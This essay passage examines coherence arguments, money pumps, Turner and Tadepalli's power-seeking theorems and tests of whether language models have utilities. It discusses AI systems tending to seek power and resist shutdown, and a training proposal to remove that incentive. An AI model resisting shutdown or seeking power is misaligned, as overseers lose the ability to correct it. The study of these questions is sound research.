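There is a money pump for gaps too. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It trades both for the album, then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. Its preferences don't require either trade, however, and it can avoid the loss by following a policy Thornley describes, of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg and the dollar would then keep the album. Gustafsson has a stronger pump, which relies on the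 principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Thornley replies that an AI system following his policy would not choose that way, because it considers options it has already turned down.

One commenter on the post pointed out that following the policy is a mistake if the agent trades for a gamble that turns out badly, because the agent might then have to refuse an improvement. Thornley accepted this and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. Another commenter argued that an agent following the policy would eventually look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said that it might take a very long time or never happen.

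A third commenter described an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z. Offered a free choice between X and Z, it sometimes takes Z. Suppose instead that X costs a penny, and that taking Z leads to offers to upgrade to Y and then to X for a penny each. The agent foresees that taking Z would cost it two pennies, so it always pays one penny for X. The later offers therefore lead it to pay to avoid Z. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He also became less confident that AI systems would know in advance what trades they would be offered, and without that assumption the case for transitivity is stronger.

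Other critics objected mainly to the title, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about coherence in a looser sense. Thornley is right on the narrower question, because exploitation does not appear in the theorems, and the money pumps need further assumptions about foresight and about how agents treat their past choices. According to Thornley, Bales takes a somewhat different view of money pumps in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Thornley has since proposed using preferential gaps by training AI systems to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown.

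If an agent's preferences have gaps but are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable continuity condition, a *set* of utility functions can still represent them. The agent prefers X to Y when X has a higher expected utility under every function in the set, and has a gap when X has a higher expected utility under some functions and Y under others.

Even a successful coherence argument would show only that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility ordering, not how the agent makes decisions. The argument also has to specify what the preferences are about. The agent that keeps trading ice cream is exploited if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. If outcomes can be whole histories, as in Shah's argument, the agent's preferences contain no inconsistency to exploit.

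### Staying alive in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli reach a conclusion about power-seeking that does not depend on coherence. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has each utility in two of the six possible orders. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives.

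| Rule | Ghost has utility 10 | Ghost has utility 5 | Ghost has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Minimise | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Accept any utility of at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour survival in four of the six orders and death in two. The satisficer favours survival in two orders and death in none, and gives them equal chances in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption to their table that all four agents strictly favour survival in two thirds of the orders, which is wrong for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds for all four agents, because it compares only the number of orders that favour survival with the number that favour death.

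The theorem covers every EU-determined rule that returns choice probabilities. An agent that aims for a utility of 5 dies only when the ghost has that utility, so it also survives in four of the six orders. An agent that chooses uniformly at random has a two-thirds chance of surviving in each order.

#### Why the ratio is at least two to one

Suppose an agent with utility function u is more likely to choose the ghost than to choose a fruit. Swap the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, and call the result v. The menu contains the same three utilities as before, and an EU-determined rule uses nothing else, so the two outcomes also swap their chances:

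P(cherry | v) = P(ghost | u) and P(ghost | v) = P(cherry | u)

Under u, the ghost is more likely than the two fruits together, so under v, the cherry alone is more likely than the ghost. The agent therefore favours survival under v. Swapping the ghost with the apple has the same effect, so each order that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival.

Two orders favouring death never share a partner. Suppose we could get v both by swapping the ghost with the cherry in one such order and by swapping the ghost with the apple in another. The first swap leaves the apple's chance unchanged and gives the cherry the ghost's old chance, which was higher than the apple's. So the cherry must be more likely than the apple under v. By the same reasoning, the second swap makes the apple more likely than the cherry. Both cannot be true, so the orders favouring survival outnumber those favouring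 death by at least two to one.

The proof needs only that the agent's choices change to match when utilities are reassigned among outcomes, which is a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. Maximin and the rule that ranks options by mean utility minus its variance also meet this condition if they break ties evenly, although neither is EU-determined. A Pac-Man that always goes left does not meet it, and dies in all six orders.

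#### The symmetry conditions

The general theorem replaces the two fruits with a set of n outcomes. More precisely, the options on one side must contain n copies of the options on the other, each made by swapping outcomes. Each swap must leave the other copies and the menu as a whole unchanged. The theorem then gives a ratio of at least n to one.

Counting options is not enough to tell which way a maximiser will go under most assignments of utilities. Suppose going right no longer leads to a sure fruit. Instead, Pac-Man can choose either a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. The right still has two options and the left has one, but neither gamble is a copy of certain death. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, in some order. If the ghost has a utility of 9, the better gamble has an expected utility of only 7, so a maximiser chooses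 death. It also chooses death if the ghost has a utility of 10, and survives only if the ghost has a utility of 0. A maximiser now chooses death under twice as many assignments as it chooses survival.

The numbers can be far larger in a richer environment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player who leaves the first room can reach many more final screens than one who stays, because the possible combinations of rooms, items and points multiply. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that maximises a reward that depends on the final screen. They show that if leaving makes n times as many final screens reachable as staying does, then at least about n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. They interpret results like these as a tendency to seek power, meaning to reach positions that keep many outcomes available.

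#### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts utility functions and gives each rearrangement equal weight, but training may produce some more often than others. If a training method gave the ghost the highest utility 90% of the time, maximisers trained that way would die 90% of the time, regardless of how many of the six orders favour survival. People also choose objectives deliberately, and few would reward an agent for dying. Predicting what real systems will do therefore requires knowing how likely training is to produce each utility function.

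It also matters whether training can change what the agent does. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early learning algorithm for video games, explored too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* under any of the rewards they consider, so rearranging the rewards made no difference to whether it left. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect by rearranging the rewards, and hence more likely to produce power-seeking agents.

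Turner has claimed online that no scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency. A developer of aspiration-based agents, the kind that Dima and colleagues study, accepted that the argument holds for maximisers, quantilisers and satisficers, but said he had seen no proof of the general claim. He suspected that the claim depended on agents choosing randomly among acceptable plans, whereas his would choose using safety criteria.

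The theorem proves the claim for rules that depend *only* on expected utility, and it assumes nothing about random choice. But an agent that also uses a safety criterion does not follow such a rule, so the two positions are compatible. Whether the criterion helps depends on what it measures. A preference for low variance in utility would change with the utilities when they were reassigned among outcomes, so the proof would still apply. The developer also suggested limiting the agent's power. Suppose Pac-Man accepts any utility of at least 3 and then takes the acceptable outcome that leaves him with the least power. He chooses the ghost whenever its utility is 10 or 5, so he now dies in four of the six orders.

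Turner later became more critical of how people had framed this work. He still thought the results were informative about agents that choose based on, for example, how many diamonds they will produce. But he called the study of optimal policies a red herring for AI safety and the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided. A footnote in the paper gives one of his reasons, which is that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the trained network will pursue reward.

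### Do language models have utilities?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have coherent values, and that they resemble expected utility maximisers more closely as they get larger. Its evidence is the models' answers to questions about what they would prefer.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

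P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This formula describes a noisy chooser. A strict maximiser with fixed tastes would choose the better outcome every time, so its choices would reveal the order of the outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The fitted gaps come from the model's inconsistency, since a larger gap means it chooses the better outcome more reliably.

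Mazeika and colleagues report four main results, which differ in what they can rule out:

- **Cycles.** In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so these models were not choosing at random. But a Boltzmann agent with T = 1 would also pass. Choosing between options with expected utilities of 4, 7 and 10, it forms a cycle less than 0.5% of the time.
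- **Fit.** The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. This is evidence of a stable ranking, but an agent that minimises or aims for a target also has a stable ranking of sure outcomes, and a utility function can describe it.
- **Lotteries.** The utility that a model assigned to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models grew larger. This also held when the model had to infer the probabilities, as with the result of an election.
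- **Free responses.** Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. An agent that took the best of four random draws from options A to D would choose C 68% of the time.

Only the test with lotteries bears directly on expected utility. An agent that aims for an expected utility of 5 could fail it badly. Among the sure outcomes, it prefers the middle one and ranks the best and worst equally, so its fitted utilities might be 1 for the middle and 0 for the other two. An even chance of the best or worst outcome would then have an average utility of 0, but the agent prefers this gamble to all three sure outcomes. A Boltzmann agent would pass, because its choices depend on expected utility and the fitted model already includes random variation. The result is therefore evidence that larger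 models weigh lotteries roughly by expected utility, but not that they maximise it. The average error can also fall even if errors on some kinds of lottery are large.

#### Tests from 2026

Later studies confirm that a ranking can predict a model's choices but disagree about how stable the ranking is. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including animals and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. The paper fitted them before running experiments on behaviour, and describes the outcome in its subtitle as a "utility-behavior gap". Utilities that accurately predict a model's stated choices may not guide what it does.

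*Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models had to compare and found less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues had found. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' preferences between countries also shift with the setting in which people use the models. If so, a single utility function fitted to answers from many settings may not describe a model's preferences well in any of those settings.

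*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models treat options with equal expected utility equally. In its test, models chose between identical portfolios. An agent whose choices were EU-determined would take each half the time, but many models favoured one position on the list. On a scale where 1 appears to mean equal treatment, the best base model scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored 0.000. Gemma 4's choices are not EU-determined, but like the maximiser that breaks ties alphabetically, it need not prefer one portfolio to its duplicate.

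The same study found that models largely respect stochastic dominance, which means preferring an option that gives a better chance of reaching every level of payoff. The odds of choosing a portfolio changed smoothly as it gradually changed into another. A strict maximiser's choices would switch abruptly at the point of indifference, so this looks more like noisy choice. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same when other options are added. The simple Boltzmann rule satisfies that condition, so it does not fit the models either.

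Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences, for instance among flights or apartments. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is a problem for software that relies on such estimates, but it is weak evidence about what the models themselves prefer.

#### Exact tests

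In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of choices fits some objective. One, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers an agent that divides a budget between claims that pay out in different states of the world. The theorem gives a condition on prices and purchases that holds if and only if the agent could be maximising expected utility with some probabilities and a concave utility function.

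For example, suppose one claim pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. An agent makes two purchases:

| Purchase | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |

In the first purchase, the agent buys more rain claims than dry ones although they cost twice as much. A maximiser of expected utility with a concave utility function would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the second purchase requires dry weather to be at least twice as likely as rain. No probabilities meet both conditions, but some utility function over whole portfolios fits both purchases, because the second portfolio cost far more than the first budget allowed. An agent's purchases can therefore pass a test for maximising a utility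 function and still fail one for maximising *expected* utility.

This distinction affects how to interpret high consistency scores. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on an index of consistency with utility maximisation, but the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. He also describes a study in which Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, with fewer in models that did more reasoning. Chadwick and colleagues found that actual money pumps can exploit models' intransitive preferences. Andrews adds that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

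#### A test that separates the rules

Most of these methods test whether a utility function fits an agent's choices. To find out which rule the agent follows, one could compare its choices from two menus. The first contains B, C and D, with expected utilities 4, 7 and 2. The second replaces each option with a 50–50 lottery between that option and the worst outcome. The table shows how often different agents would choose each option, in the order B, C, D.

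| Rule | First menu | Second menu |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0, 100%, 0 | 0, 100%, 0 |
| Maximise, but choose at random 6% of the time | 2%, 96%, 2% | 2%, 96%, 2% |
| Minimise | 0, 0, 100% | 0, 0, 100% |
| Aim for the EU nearest 5 | 100%, 0, 0 | 0, 100%, 0 |
| Accept any EU of at least 3 | 50%, 50%, 0 | 0, 100%, 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 4.7%, 94.6%, 0.6% | 17.1%, 76.6%, 6.3% |
| Take the best of two random draws | 33%, 56%, 11% | 33%, 56%, 11% |

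With the first menu alone, the tester would need many repetitions to distinguish a Boltzmann agent from a maximiser that occasionally slips. The second menu makes the difference obvious, because the mixing makes the Boltzmann agent much less consistent but does not change how often the maximiser slips. The tester would also need to show language models the options in every order, because these models favour certain positions.

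A third menu can test whether the agent's choices depend only on expected utility. The tester finds the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is equally likely to choose the gamble or the sure middle outcome. If that chance is 40%, A and B have the same expected utility, so replacing B with A on the first menu should not change how often the agent chooses each option. An agent that dislikes risk in utility itself would choose A more often than it had chosen B.

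None of these menus can distinguish a minimiser of u from a maximiser of −u. Telling them apart requires independent evidence of what the agent is supposed to value. A tester could assign points to the outcomes, tell the agent to use them as its utilities, and swap the points of the best and worst outcomes. A maximiser of points would switch from C to D, and a minimiser would switch from D to C. An agent that ignored the points would not change its choice.
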